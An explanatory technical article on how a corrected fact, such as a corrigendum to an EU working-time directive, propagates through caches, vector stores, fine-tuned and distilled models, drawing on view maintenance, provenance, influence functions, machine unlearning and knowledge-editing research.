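# How Factual Corrections Reach Caches, Embeddings, Fine-Tuned Models and Distilled Models

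## What a correction has to reach

A factual correction replaces a false or outdated statement in a source with the right one, or gives notice that the statement no longer holds. By the time a publisher issues it, other people have often copied the source, indexed it for search or trained a language model on it. Anything built from a source is a derived artifact. A derived artifact is stale if it still contains a value the source has since corrected, and it stays stale until someone passes the correction on.

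The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002) regulates the working time of lorry and coach crews in the European Union. In the English text, Article 9(b) requires employers to keep records of those hours for at least two years after the end of the period covered. The French text published in the EU's Official Journal on 23 March 2002 gave "au moins un an" (at least one year). Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a study of how often such errors survive in public datasets, reports that a corrigendum (an official EU correction notice) changed the French to two years. The English wording was probably right from the start, since Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, already gave two years in a summary of April 2002.

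A corrigendum is a separate notice, often very short, that leaves the original page unchanged. The European Parliament's *Corrigendum to Directive 2014/47/EU*, which concerns roadside inspections of commercial vehicles, is little more than an instruction to read 20 May 2020 instead of 20 May 2016. Obvious errors in a single language version have their own procedure. Under it, member states had eight days to comment on the Council of the EU's *Rectificatif à la directive (UE) 2022/2464* (2024), which corrects only the French version of a directive on company sustainability reporting.

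Both the wrong and the right wording therefore remain in circulation. A French Senate website holds a copy of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/15/CE* (2002) as originally printed, in which Article 9(b) still reads "au moins un an". The copy accurately reproduces an official text that was wrong, so a reader who checks an answer containing the error against it will find the same error and take it for confirmation.

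### From one sentence to eight artifacts

Suppose a company in Lille sells an assistant that answers hauliers' questions about transport law. Each step the company takes is ordinary, and it takes all of them before anyone there hears of the corrigendum.

It begins by downloading the French directive from the Senate website. This web copy is readable text, so anyone who searches it for "un an" will find the error. The directive is too long to give a language model with every question, so a program splits the copy into text chunks of a few hundred words. The chunk containing Article 9 is still readable, but it may have lost the title and date needed to match it to the corrigendum.

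Another model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The company keeps the embeddings in a vector store, a database that finds texts by how close their embeddings are. Nobody can read "one year" in the numbers, but the database normally stores each embedding with its chunk, so anyone who finds the stale chunk can find its embedding too. Editing the chunk does not change the embedding until a program recomputes it.

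A haulier now asks how long to keep time sheets. The assistant retrieves the chunk and answers "at least one year". It saves the exchange in a semantic cache, a store of past answers that it reuses when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The cached answer is readable text, but the cache finds it through the embedding of the question, and the entry may not record which chunk the answer came from. The assistant may also save a key-value cache, the internal state that a model computes while processing a text, to avoid processing the chunk again. Like an embedding, this state is a block of numbers that depends on a particular text.

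The assistant runs on a base model, a general language model that another developer trained on a large collection of web pages. Suppose that collection included both the Senate copy and the English directive. During training, a program slightly adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for each passage. Nothing in the trained model links those weights to the French text. The company then trains this model further on its own library of French transport law, producing a fine-tuned model. The error could now have entered the weights from two sources, the developer's collection and the company's own copy.

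To save money, the company also wants a smaller model. It has the fine-tuned model write a synthetic dataset of several thousand practice questions with answers, using the chunks as seed documents. This puts the fact back into readable text, but in different words. One question asks whether the directive's minimum would allow a haulier to destroy, in March 2026, the records for a period that ended in December 2024. The answer in the dataset is yes. Under the corrected text it is no, but a search for "un an" would miss the error because the phrase does not occur. Finally, in distillation, the company trains the small model, the student, to imitate the fine-tuned model's answers to these questions. The student then has the error in its weights, although the directive was never in its training data.

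Researchers disagree about how far a fact is stored in a particular place in a model's weights. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained that developers can fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the source code, but they do not know which of a language model's billions of parameters to change. An influential line of research gives more reason for hope. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method ROME, whose inventors found evidence that factual associations sit in localized parts of a model that can be edited directly. They used causal tracing, in which a researcher garbles the model's input, then restores its internal states piece by piece to see which of them bring back the right answer.

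Later tracing results are less consistent. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through three wordings, and the method pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 of the model. Results tended to fall in the same region, but not reliably in one layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the directive's case because it deals with rules. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their strongest effect in earlier layers, and concrete instances of the same rule in middle layers. If the same holds for the two-year duty, the general statement and the worked example about March 2026 depend on partly different weights, and a change that corrects one may not correct the other.

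### Replacing, deleting and labelling

According to Gracia, dataset builders could drop, replace or flag a corrected text if the link to the correction came with it. The same three options exist for every artifact in the company's system, but what they involve depends on how the artifact stores the fact.

| Artifact | Replace | Delete | Label as superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web copy or text chunk | Write "two years" for "one year" | Remove the passage | Add a note about the corrigendum |
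| Embedding | Compute it again from the corrected chunk | Remove the entry from the vector store | Put the note in the chunk's database record |
| Cached answer | Generate and save a new answer | Remove the entry | Mark the entry as no longer usable (invalidation) |
| Synthetic question set | Rewrite the affected questions and answers | Remove them | Mark them so that later training skips them |
| Base model, fine-tuned model or student | Change the weights by knowledge editing or retraining | Reduce the influence of the old passage (unlearning) | No field for a note, so it has to go in the prompt |

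Replacement is the most direct remedy, but someone has to know the right value and every place where the old one has ended up. Those places are hard to find without lineage, the record of which artifacts were built from which, and by what step. Deletion needs less information but leaves a gap, which is sometimes filled correctly. If the company fixes the chunk and then deletes the cached answer, the next haulier's question produces a new, correct one. If it clears the cache first, the assistant retrieves the stale chunk and saves the same wrong answer again.

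Labelling keeps the old wording and adds a note that it no longer applies. It can be combined with replacement, as in the consolidated texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's public law database. These merge an act with its later amendments and corrections, and tag the parts that come from a corrigendum. The consolidated texts are for documentation only and have no legal effect. A label is useful only if whatever reads the text next takes account of it. Gracia found that larger models do so when the label is in the prompt, but did not measure the effect of labels in training data.

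Developers can also correct a model's answers without changing its weights. Mitchell's group at Stanford built a system, SERAC, that keeps a list of corrections outside the model and overrides the model's output when a question falls under one of them. Mitchell compared the list to a notebook in a student's back pocket. With such a list, the company's assistant could answer "two years" the same afternoon. The weights would still be stale, though, and a student model trained on answers from the bare model would learn "one year". Mitchell suggested using the same kind of training to move the corrections into the weights, by training a new copy of the model to imitate the model and the list together. The list could then be emptied.

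### Three tests of success

The easiest test is whether the artifact states the corrected value. Reading a text chunk once is enough to check this, but a model needs many questions because it can give the right answer to one wording and the old answer to another. Mitchell described two ways an update can fail, using the example of Rishi Sunak becoming the British prime minister. If the update changes too few parameters, the model may name Sunak only after one particular sequence of words. If it changes too many, the model may also name Sunak when someone asks for the prime minister of India. In the company's case, a good correction makes the assistant answer "two years" to any reasonable wording of the question about working-time records, without changing its answers about other kinds of record.

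A correction must also change the other facts that depend on the corrected one, which is harder. Researchers call the set of these facts the edit's ripple effect. If Sunak is prime minister, then a question about the prime minister's children should bring up Sunak's children and not Boris Johnson's. Mitchell told Stanford HAI that MEND, his group's earlier method for editing weights directly, did not do this well, and that SERAC did it only to some extent. For the directive, the dependent facts mostly involve dates. A model may state the two-year minimum and still tell the haulier in March 2026 that the directive would allow it to discard its records from 2024. Users of a legal assistant tend to ask about their own records and dates, so this kind of error would likely do more harm than failing to quote the article.

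The strictest test is the rebuild standard: the artifact behaves as if it had been built from the corrected source. Let S be the original source, S′ the corrected one, and B the process that builds the artifact, so that the stale artifact is B(S). A correction procedure C meets the standard if

C(B(S)) ≈ B(S′).

Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. For models, ≈ therefore compares the range of behaviour that each side would produce over many runs. The standard covers effects that nobody thought to ask about, including damage. If an edit fixes Article 9(b) but makes the model worse at an unrelated task, the edited model differs from the rebuilt one and fails. For an artifact late in the chain, B has to include every earlier step, because retraining the student on questions and answers from the stale fine-tuned model would reproduce the error.

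Checking the standard directly requires building B(S′) for comparison. This takes almost no compute for an embedding, but for a base model it takes the full training run that editing was supposed to avoid.

The rebuild standard does not guarantee a true answer either. A base model retrained on a collection with the corrected French text may still learn "one year" from an uncorrected copy, such as the one on the Senate website. It may also never learn such an obscure provision. Conversely, a model with a well-made notebook can answer every question about Article 9(b) correctly while its weights are nowhere near those of a rebuilt model. Anyone who reports that a correction "worked" should therefore name the test and say whether they tested the weights alone or the whole assistant.

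### Correction and deletion for privacy

Much of the research on removing information from trained models began with privacy. When a person asks a developer to remove their data, the developer tries to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on it. In the notation above, the target is B(S without d), where d is the person's data. The removal succeeds if the information is absent, so a model that can produce no information about the person passes.

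A correction has a different target, B(S with d replaced by d′), where d′ is the right statement. If the company only removes "one year" from its model, the model might decline to answer the haulier's question, or guess. It might also answer correctly, because the English directive, which gives two years, was in the base model's training data too. But that would be luck, and a fact that appears in only one source would have no second text to supply the right value. Corrective unlearning, which removes the effect of wrong training data to improve accuracy, faces this problem whenever users need the right value.

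Privacy deletion is stricter than factual correction about what may remain. Any recoverable trace of a person's address is a failure, even if the model never outputs it in normal use. An old value in a legal text is not secret and can be worth keeping. A lawyer in a dispute about records destroyed in 2003 may need to know that the French text once gave one year and that a corrigendum changed it. A model that keeps both values and marks the old one as superseded can give both the lawyer and the haulier the answer they need, although it would fail by the standards of privacy deletion.

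## What theory says about updating derived artifacts

### Stored query results

A database user who runs the same slow query every morning can save its result as a materialized view, a stored table that the database can read at once. The view goes stale when someone changes one of the records behind it. Incremental view maintenance works out the change to the view from the change to the records, without running the whole query again. Yadav, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Enzyme*, describe a system that does this at the data company Databricks. If Q is the query, T the old table, T′ the corrected table and ΔQ the change to the view, the system has to find a ΔQ for which

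Q(T′) = Q(T) ⊕ ΔQ,

where ⊕ means carrying out a list of deletions and insertions. This is the rebuild standard with an equals sign in place of ≈.

Suppose the company in Lille keeps a table of 40 record-keeping duties, with the minimum period for each in years, and a view that holds the average period. The periods add up to 130 years, so the average is 3.25. The database also stores the sum and the count. The corrigendum to Article 9(b) reaches the table as one deletion (a row with the value 1) and one insertion (a row with the value 2). The sum becomes 130 − 1 + 2 = 131, the count stays at 40, and the average becomes 131/40 = 3.275. The program never reads the other 39 rows, and it would do no more work if there were 39 million of them. The Databricks system handles averages this way, keeping the sum and count in hidden columns. A median cannot be calculated from sums, so the system recomputes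 it, but only for groups of rows that contain a change.

Views can also draw on other views. In the system that *F-IVM* (2023) describes, a change to one table travels up through every view between that table and the final result. Storing these intermediate views can take a lot of space. *Recent Increments in Incremental View Maintenance* (2024) gives an example with three tables of up to N rows each, in which a helper view stores two of them combined. A changed row in the third table then needs a single lookup, but the helper view can grow to the order of N² entries. A changed row in either of the combined tables can still take time proportional to N.

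Exact maintenance also requires a query that gives the same result each time it runs on the same data. Yadav and colleagues use the example of a view that draws a random number for each row and keeps the row only if the number exceeds 0.5. When someone deletes a source row, the program draws a new number to decide whether the row was in the view. If the row was there but the new number is 0.3, the program wrongly leaves it in. Where the system cannot rewrite such a query or treat it as a special case, it recomputes the whole view. The company's synthetic question set can have the same problem, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. A second run on the old text would not reproduce the old questions, so the company can find and remove them only if it recorded which questions came from which chunk.

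### Reasons and lineage

Many stored statements are inferred from other statements rather than calculated by a formula, as an average is. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, later renamed a reason maintenance system, for programs that make such inferences. The system stores each belief with one or more reasons, each of which lists the other beliefs used to infer it. When the program gives up a belief, the system cancels every reason that lists that belief and withdraws any belief left with no reasons. It then repeats the process for each belief it has withdrawn.

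The belief that a haulier may, in March 2026, destroy the records for a period that ended in December 2024 follows from the one-year minimum and the end date. The corrigendum removes the minimum, so the system withdraws the belief unless it has another reason that does not involve the minimum. Beliefs must not support each other in a circle, so each needs a chain of reasons that starts outside the circle. The company could easily create a circle by writing practice questions from its cached answers, training a model on them and then refilling the cache from that model.

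Database researchers call lineage "provenance" and distinguish several kinds. In *Why and Where*, an early paper on the subject, Buneman and Tan asked where a piece of data came from and how it got there. Where-lineage covers only copied values, and records the place in the input from which a program copied each one. Under the rules in *Provenance Traces* (2008), a copied value keeps the label of its source, while a sum or other computed value gets a blank label. Where-lineage would therefore connect the cached answer "at least one year" to the Senate copy, but not the answer about March 2026, which the assistant worked out from a rule and a date.

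How-lineage records how the inputs combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings*, gave each input record a symbol and wrote the lineage of each output as a polynomial, with + for alternative derivations and · for inputs used together. Let a stand for the Senate copy, b for a trade handbook that also gives one year, and d for the end date. The answer about March 2026 then has the lineage

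(a + b) · d = a·d + b·d.

To withdraw a source, the program sets its symbol to 0. Setting a to 0 leaves b·d, so the answer can still be derived from the uncorrected handbook. The number in front of a term is how many derivations it stands for, and an exponent is how many times each of those derivations uses a source. *Principles of scalable data management*, a set of course slides by Gatterbauer, reproduces the example 2r² + rs, which describes an output with three derivations. Two of them use r twice, and the third uses r and s once each. The output can still be derived without s, but not without r.

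Setting a symbol to 0 deletes a source. To replace a source, the program has to rerun the surviving derivations, which the polynomial identifies, with the new value. *Data Flow Control* (2026) lists difference, recursion and windowing (calculations over a moving range of rows) as operations with no agreed polynomial. Difference matters for corrections because it lets a new input remove an output. For example, a list of "provisions without a corrigendum" loses an entry when a corrigendum arrives.

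### Why training is different

Training adjusts the weights many times, and each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one left. In its simplest form, step t is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(zₜ, θₜ),

where θₜ is the list of all the weights, zₜ is the training record used at that step, L is the loss (a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse), ∇L is its gradient, or slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small constant. If zₜ changes, so does θₜ₊₁, and from then on the model computes every gradient at slightly different weights, even for records about unrelated subjects. Subtracting the old record's adjustment and adding the new one's would leave all those later differences in place. The how-lineage of a single weight could therefore include every record in the collection.

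Randomness in training makes the effect of a single record even harder to isolate. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning* that programs shuffle the records and that parallel processors finish in varying order.

Some older learning methods behave like the stored average. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang, who introduced machine unlearning, had the learning algorithm work from a small number of sums over the data instead of the individual records. Removing a record then means updating the sums. This works if the sums the algorithm needs are fixed before training starts. In neural network training they are not, because each gradient depends on the steps before it. Bourtoule and colleagues write that in such cases the method's error can grow without limit unless the number of steps is small.

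### Estimating the effect of one replaced record

Without retraining, a developer can still estimate what a corrected record would have done to the weights. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s for this purpose. Let z₁ to zₙ be the training records, and suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss

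R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now shift a small amount of emphasis, ε, from the wrong record z to the right one, z*. The quantity to minimise becomes

R(θ) + ε [L(z*, θ) − L(z, θ)].

With ε = 0 this is the original problem, and with ε = 1/n the right record has completely replaced the wrong one. Call the resulting change in the weights Δ. The slope must be zero at the new minimum too. If Δ is small, the slope of R there is roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. Ignoring smaller terms,

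HΔ + ε [∇L(z*, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)] ≈ 0.

Solving for Δ and setting ε = 1/n gives the estimate:

new weights ≈ θ̂ − (1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z*, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

The bracket is the difference between the gradients for the right and the wrong record, both taken at the old weights. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts this difference into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions that the other records constrain only weakly. Readers who check the formula against Koh and Liang's paper may find an extra minus sign in one line, but the equations after it match the version here.

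We can check this estimate on the average from the database example by treating it as a model with a single weight θ and the loss ½(θ − z)². The best weight is the average, 3.25, and H is 1. The bracket is (3.25 − 2) − (3.25 − 1) = −1, so the new weight is 3.25 + 1/40 = 3.275, the same as in the database example. The estimate is exact here because the loss is quadratic and the replacement does not change its curvature.

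Large language models do not meet the derivation's conditions, which are that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points to the same assumption. A deep network's loss has many dips and flat stretches, where H may have no inverse or may give a direction that leads uphill. Size is also an obstacle, since H would have about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing H out by computing only its product with particular lists of numbers.

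They tested how far the estimate holds when its assumptions fail. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single records closely matched the effects of retraining without them. They also tried a small neural network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, after adding a correction term to make H usable. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each record and training the existing network further, not by retraining it from scratch. That correlation is good enough to rank records by importance, but it does not show that the adjusted weights would match those of a rebuilt model.

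Ranking may be the better use of the method for corrections. Koh and Liang reversed the labels on 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and used influence scores to choose which emails to check by hand. Their method repaired the dataset with fewer checks than choosing at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

The estimate also assumes a small change. Correcting one record among millions may be small enough, but correcting thousands of copies of a false statement may not be. Koh and Liang left such broad changes as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds second-order terms for groups of records but keeps the convexity assumption.

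### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues instead changed how training works so that a later change to the data requires less retraining. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and their votes determine each answer. If a record changes, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The method targets deletion for privacy, but replacing a record with a corrected one requires essentially the same work. The guarantee is close to the rebuild standard, since the updated models must have the same distribution as models that never saw the deleted record.

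With s equal shards, one request costs about 1/s of a full retraining. The saving shrinks when several requests arrive together, because they usually fall in different shards. For n records and k requests, the expected number of records to retrain on is

n (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵏ) − k.

If a million records are split into 20 shards, one request requires retraining on about 50,000 records, or 5% of the data. Twenty requests raise that share to 64%, and 60 requests raise it to 95%. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears at about three requests per shard.

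Slicing saves a little more. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. A change in the last slice then requires only the last stage of training, while a change in the first requires all of it. On average, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster. The experiments combined 20 shards with 50 slices per shard:

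| Data | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5 accuracy) |

Accuracy drops on ImageNet because each model sees too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other images makes the drop much smaller. In one such test with 10 shards, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by less than one point. But the starting model is not sharded, so retraining a shard's model cannot correct an error that came from the starting model's training data.

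Factual corrections would strain the method because each copy of a false statement counts as a separate request, and 60 copies spread at random over 20 shards would require almost complete retraining. A developer could put all the copies in one shard, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest doing with records that people are likely to want deleted. But then only one of the 20 models would be trained on Article 9(b), and the other 19 could outvote it.

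Differential privacy limits the effect of each record before anyone asks for a change. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a promise that the output stays roughly the same with or without any one person's data. Applied to single records, it would keep an error in one record from having much effect on the model, but it would also keep the model from learning much from the only record with the right value.

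### From teacher to student

Distillation undoes the isolation that SISA provides. Usually, all the teacher's parts jointly label the student's training examples with a probability for each possible answer. If one teacher shard changes, the labels can change on every example. Every part of the student learned from those labels, so the developer has to retrain the whole student, even if it has shards of its own.

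Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, avoid this with a method called PURGE. It assigns each part of the teacher to exactly one part of the student. With 32 teacher parts and 8 student parts, each student part learns only from its own four teacher parts. Each student part's training data is split into four chunks. The first teacher part labels chunk 1, the first two label chunk 2, and so on until all four label chunk 4.

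Suppose the uncorrected directive was in the third teacher's shard. The developer retrains that teacher, has the enlarged groups label chunks 3 and 4 again, and resumes training the student part from the weights saved after chunk 2. The other seven student parts stay as they are. If the directive also served as a seed document for the student's own data, the developer has to correct that example too, which involves at most one more student part.

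For u student parts, c teachers per student part and r slices per chunk, the expected speed-up over retraining the whole student is

u × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3).

The fraction is never below 1, so the student retrains at least u times faster. With 8 student parts, four teachers each and one slice per chunk, the formula gives a factor of 10.7. With 32 student parts and one teacher each, it gives 32, and Quan and colleagues measured about the same speedup on handwritten digits over 100 requests. Their timings don't include retraining the teacher or producing the new labels. Producing labels takes little compute for small image classifiers, but it could take a lot where a large language model has to write thousands of answers again.

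The student lost almost no accuracy compared with one that learned from the whole teacher. With 32 parts on each side, it scored 97.16% against 97.08% on handwritten digits and 83.09% against 83.44% on house numbers. On a harder set with 100 image categories, both kinds of student scored about 26% to 27%, but the sharded teacher reached only 30.5%. That teacher is too weak to deploy, so the result provides little evidence about large models. A developer must also adopt the scheme before the first training run, which the company in Lille did not do.

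### Which other beliefs have to change

Sharded retraining does not require a list of the facts that depend on the corrected one, because the affected part of the model is retrained on its data. Knowledge editing changes an existing model, so someone has to decide what else should change with the edited fact. The correction often does not settle this. Suppose two beliefs about an internal manual are encoded in the company's assistant: that the manual follows the legal minimum, and that it specifies one year. Once the minimum is two years, at least one of these beliefs is false. Logic does not determine which, so someone has to check the manual.

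Philosophers and logicians have long studied such choices. The best-known theory, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, is called AGM after their initials. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. To revise the set, the person first gives up enough beliefs to remove any conflict with the new sentence, then adds it. Under AGM's rules, the revised set must contain the new sentence, be consistent if that sentence is, and keep as much of the old set as possible. In the manual example, keeping either belief satisfies these rules equally well. AGM leaves the choice to a selection function, a ranking of the options that has to come from outside the rules.

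A truth maintenance system instead withdraws a conclusion once nothing supports it. Suppose the company concluded that its storage room was big enough based only on the one-year minimum. The room may well hold two years of records too, so an approach that keeps whatever is consistent with the correction can retain that conclusion. A truth maintenance system withdraws it, which the company would probably want, because someone would then check the room. But the system can do this only because it stores the reasons for its conclusions, and a language model's weights contain no such record.

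*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge editing inherits these difficulties. In one example, a model is told that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian or both something else, and no accepted method determines how likely the model should then consider each option. Edit requests also usually come without a source, although a rational reader would give an official corrigendum more weight than an anonymous comment. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that a few training steps that make one answer more probable would cause any wider revision, since ordinary training never teaches a model to revise its beliefs.

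They built an artificial world so that they would have definite right answers to compare with. Their training text contained 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) about 100,000 facts, in which some properties made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same data. Then they edited single facts in the language model and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. The language model gave the edited fact correctly every time, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, it was right in 1% of cases.

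Larger models may do better. This one was small and had not learned the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" even before the edits. Hase and colleagues also tested only one editing method. The dependent facts in their test were only probable, whereas most studies of ripple effects test facts that follow with certainty, as the dates follow from the two-year minimum.

Full retraining does not fully solve the problem, because people also draw conclusions from errors and publish them. A trade handbook that advises hauliers to clear out their files after a year is a separate source and, like the uncorrected Senate copy, could pass the error on to a retrained model. To prevent this, someone has to decide which other documents in the collection to revise, and the corrigendum to the directive does not list them.

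## Experiments on vector stores and agent memory

### Re-indexing a changed document

A vector store can meet the rebuild standard cheaply, because a program can recompute the embeddings of a corrected document and leave all the others alone. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the usual procedure. When a document changes, the program:

1. finds every chunk stored under that document's identifier;
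2. deletes those chunks and their embeddings;
3. splits the new version into chunks;
4. computes an embedding for each new chunk;
5. inserts the results, with a version number and the time of indexing.

The program deletes all the old version's chunks first because the new version may split differently. If it replaced chunks one by one and the new version had one fewer, the last old chunk would stay in the store.

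Some systems avoid re-embedding a whole document when one word changes. The index in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, with each chunk and reuses the embedding if the hash has not changed. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 120 pairs of successive Wikipedia revisions in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* and found that how much text needs re-embedding depends on where the program cuts it. If every chunk has the same length, one added word moves all the later boundaries, and 57% of the English text and 68% of the Chinese text needed new embeddings. Cutting at paragraph breaks where possible lowered these shares to 38% and 56%. After an edit to 0.13% of one English article, the program had to re-embed 49% of the text with equal chunks and 8% with paragraph breaks. Search quality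 hardly differed between the methods.

### What the procedure misses

If the company in Lille did not store a document identifier with each chunk, it would have to search for the stale text. The store may also hold a second copy of the directive under another name, perhaps a PDF from a trade association. Updating the Senate copy leaves the PDF's chunks in place. An employee's summary of the directive has its own identifier, as does an extracted fact such as "minimum period for time sheets: one year". Without lineage, the program cannot trace the directive to either of them.

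If the program also indexes the corrigendum, it assigns a new identifier and deletes nothing. The store then holds both the old provision and a short notice that replaces one year with two, and the haulier's question may retrieve either or both. Most of the experiments below concern stores like this, which contain an old and a new statement of the same fact.

### How long an update takes

Many systems keep text and metadata in one database and embeddings in another. An update then takes two writes, and a search that runs between them can return outdated results. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) measured a mean gap of 3.54 milliseconds in such a split system and zero in a unified database, which makes both changes in a single transaction. They used 50,000 documents and simulated the split system with separate tables in PostgreSQL, a relational database. The 3.54 milliseconds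 is also the split system's mean write time, so it mainly reflects how fast PostgreSQL writes. According to Roitman, new entries in distributed vector databases typically take seconds to minutes to become searchable.

These delays start when a program writes the update, which may be long after the correction appears. According to *LiveVectorLake* (2026), companies often collect changes and refresh their indexes hourly or daily. If the company in Lille re-indexes each night, a correction that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average, about 12 million times as long as the gap in the split system. Re-indexing also only works if the source has been corrected. A nightly job that downloaded the Senate copy again would find the same text and change nothing.

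### Why similarity cannot identify a correction

A program that replaces stored statements when a new one is similar enough would have to distinguish corrections from repetitions. Similarity makes this hard to do, because a correction can change very little, as from "The minimum is one year" to "The minimum is two years", while a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original.

In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Neeraj Yadav (2026) tested whether embedding similarity can distinguish repetitions from contradictions, using 98 pairs of statements. Mean cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for repetitions. When Yadav used a similarity threshold to identify repetitions, the best threshold had a precision of 0.67, so a third of the pairs it classed as repetitions were something else. A randomly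 chosen repetition scored higher than a randomly chosen other pair 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The last two figures compare repetitions with all the other pairs, which include contradictions but also 22 pairs of overlapping statements suitable for merging. Those 22 pairs had the highest mean similarity (0.938). The sample is also small. Still, the nearly equal means for contradictions and repetitions support Yadav's conclusion, and the reason they are nearly equal applies to any short correction.

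Yadav's own system, MemStrata, does not use similarity when it can split a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "working-time records", "minimum period" and "one year". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, the system closes the old entry and links it to the new one. Searches return only open entries. Yadav tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as renamed functions and new configuration values. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with plain retrieval. With MemStrata, it did so in 3% of cases on one set and in none on the other three.

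The test suited MemStrata in two ways. The statements followed simple templates, which made the three parts easy to extract, and Yadav expects messier text to be harder. The statements also had no dates or labels, so plain retrieval had no information about which came later. Yadav left these out on purpose, because removing a telltale label from an earlier version of the test had lowered competing methods' scores by up to 14 points.

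### StaleBench

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, ran a larger test on real facts with dates, drawn from a dataset of Wikidata facts that lists which values held in each year from 2010 to 2020. Murshed kept the 892 facts that had one value at a time and changed at least once, such as an athlete's team or the head of a government, and used 424 to tune the methods and 468 to test them. A program turned each value into a sentence, added the sentences to a store in chronological order, and then asked for the current value without naming any value. For example, the store might hold the statements that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and that he rides for TotalEnergies, and the question would be which team he rides for now.

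| Method | Current value ranked first | Old value ranked first | Old and current values both in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% |
| Embedding search, top two results sorted by date | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Overwriting, with exact matching of names | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Overwriting, with perfect knowledge of which statements belong together | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |

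Plain embedding search does little better than chance because the old and current statements match the name in the question about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date usually puts the current statement first, but leaves the old one in the text the model reads. With sorting, the current value came first for 96.7% of the facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, since the newest version may not be among the top two. A directive with a single corrigendum has two versions, so it belongs to the easier group.

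StaleBench covers facts that changed, and Murshed leaves out explicit retractions. Sagan did ride for Bora-Hansgrohe, whereas the one-year minimum was probably never right. The search problem is much the same in both cases because the store holds two similar statements. But a correction may include wording that identifies the error, and StaleBench does not measure whether models use that wording.

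### What the model does with both versions

Murshed next gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and checked their answers. Each model answered once without dates and once with the year shown beside each statement.

| Method | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
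| Top two results sorted by date | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwriting, with exact matching of names | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Without dates, sorting made Qwen's answers worse, even though the right statement came first twice as often. The prompt listed the best result first, which put the old statements closer to the question, and Qwen tended to answer from the last statement. In a separate test with one current and one old statement, Qwen was right 85.0% of the time when the current one came last and 31.4% when it came first. The order made little difference to GLM, which scored 63.7% and 59.2%. Both models scored about 99% when they saw only the current statement, so adding one old statement lowered GLM's score by at least 35 points in either order.

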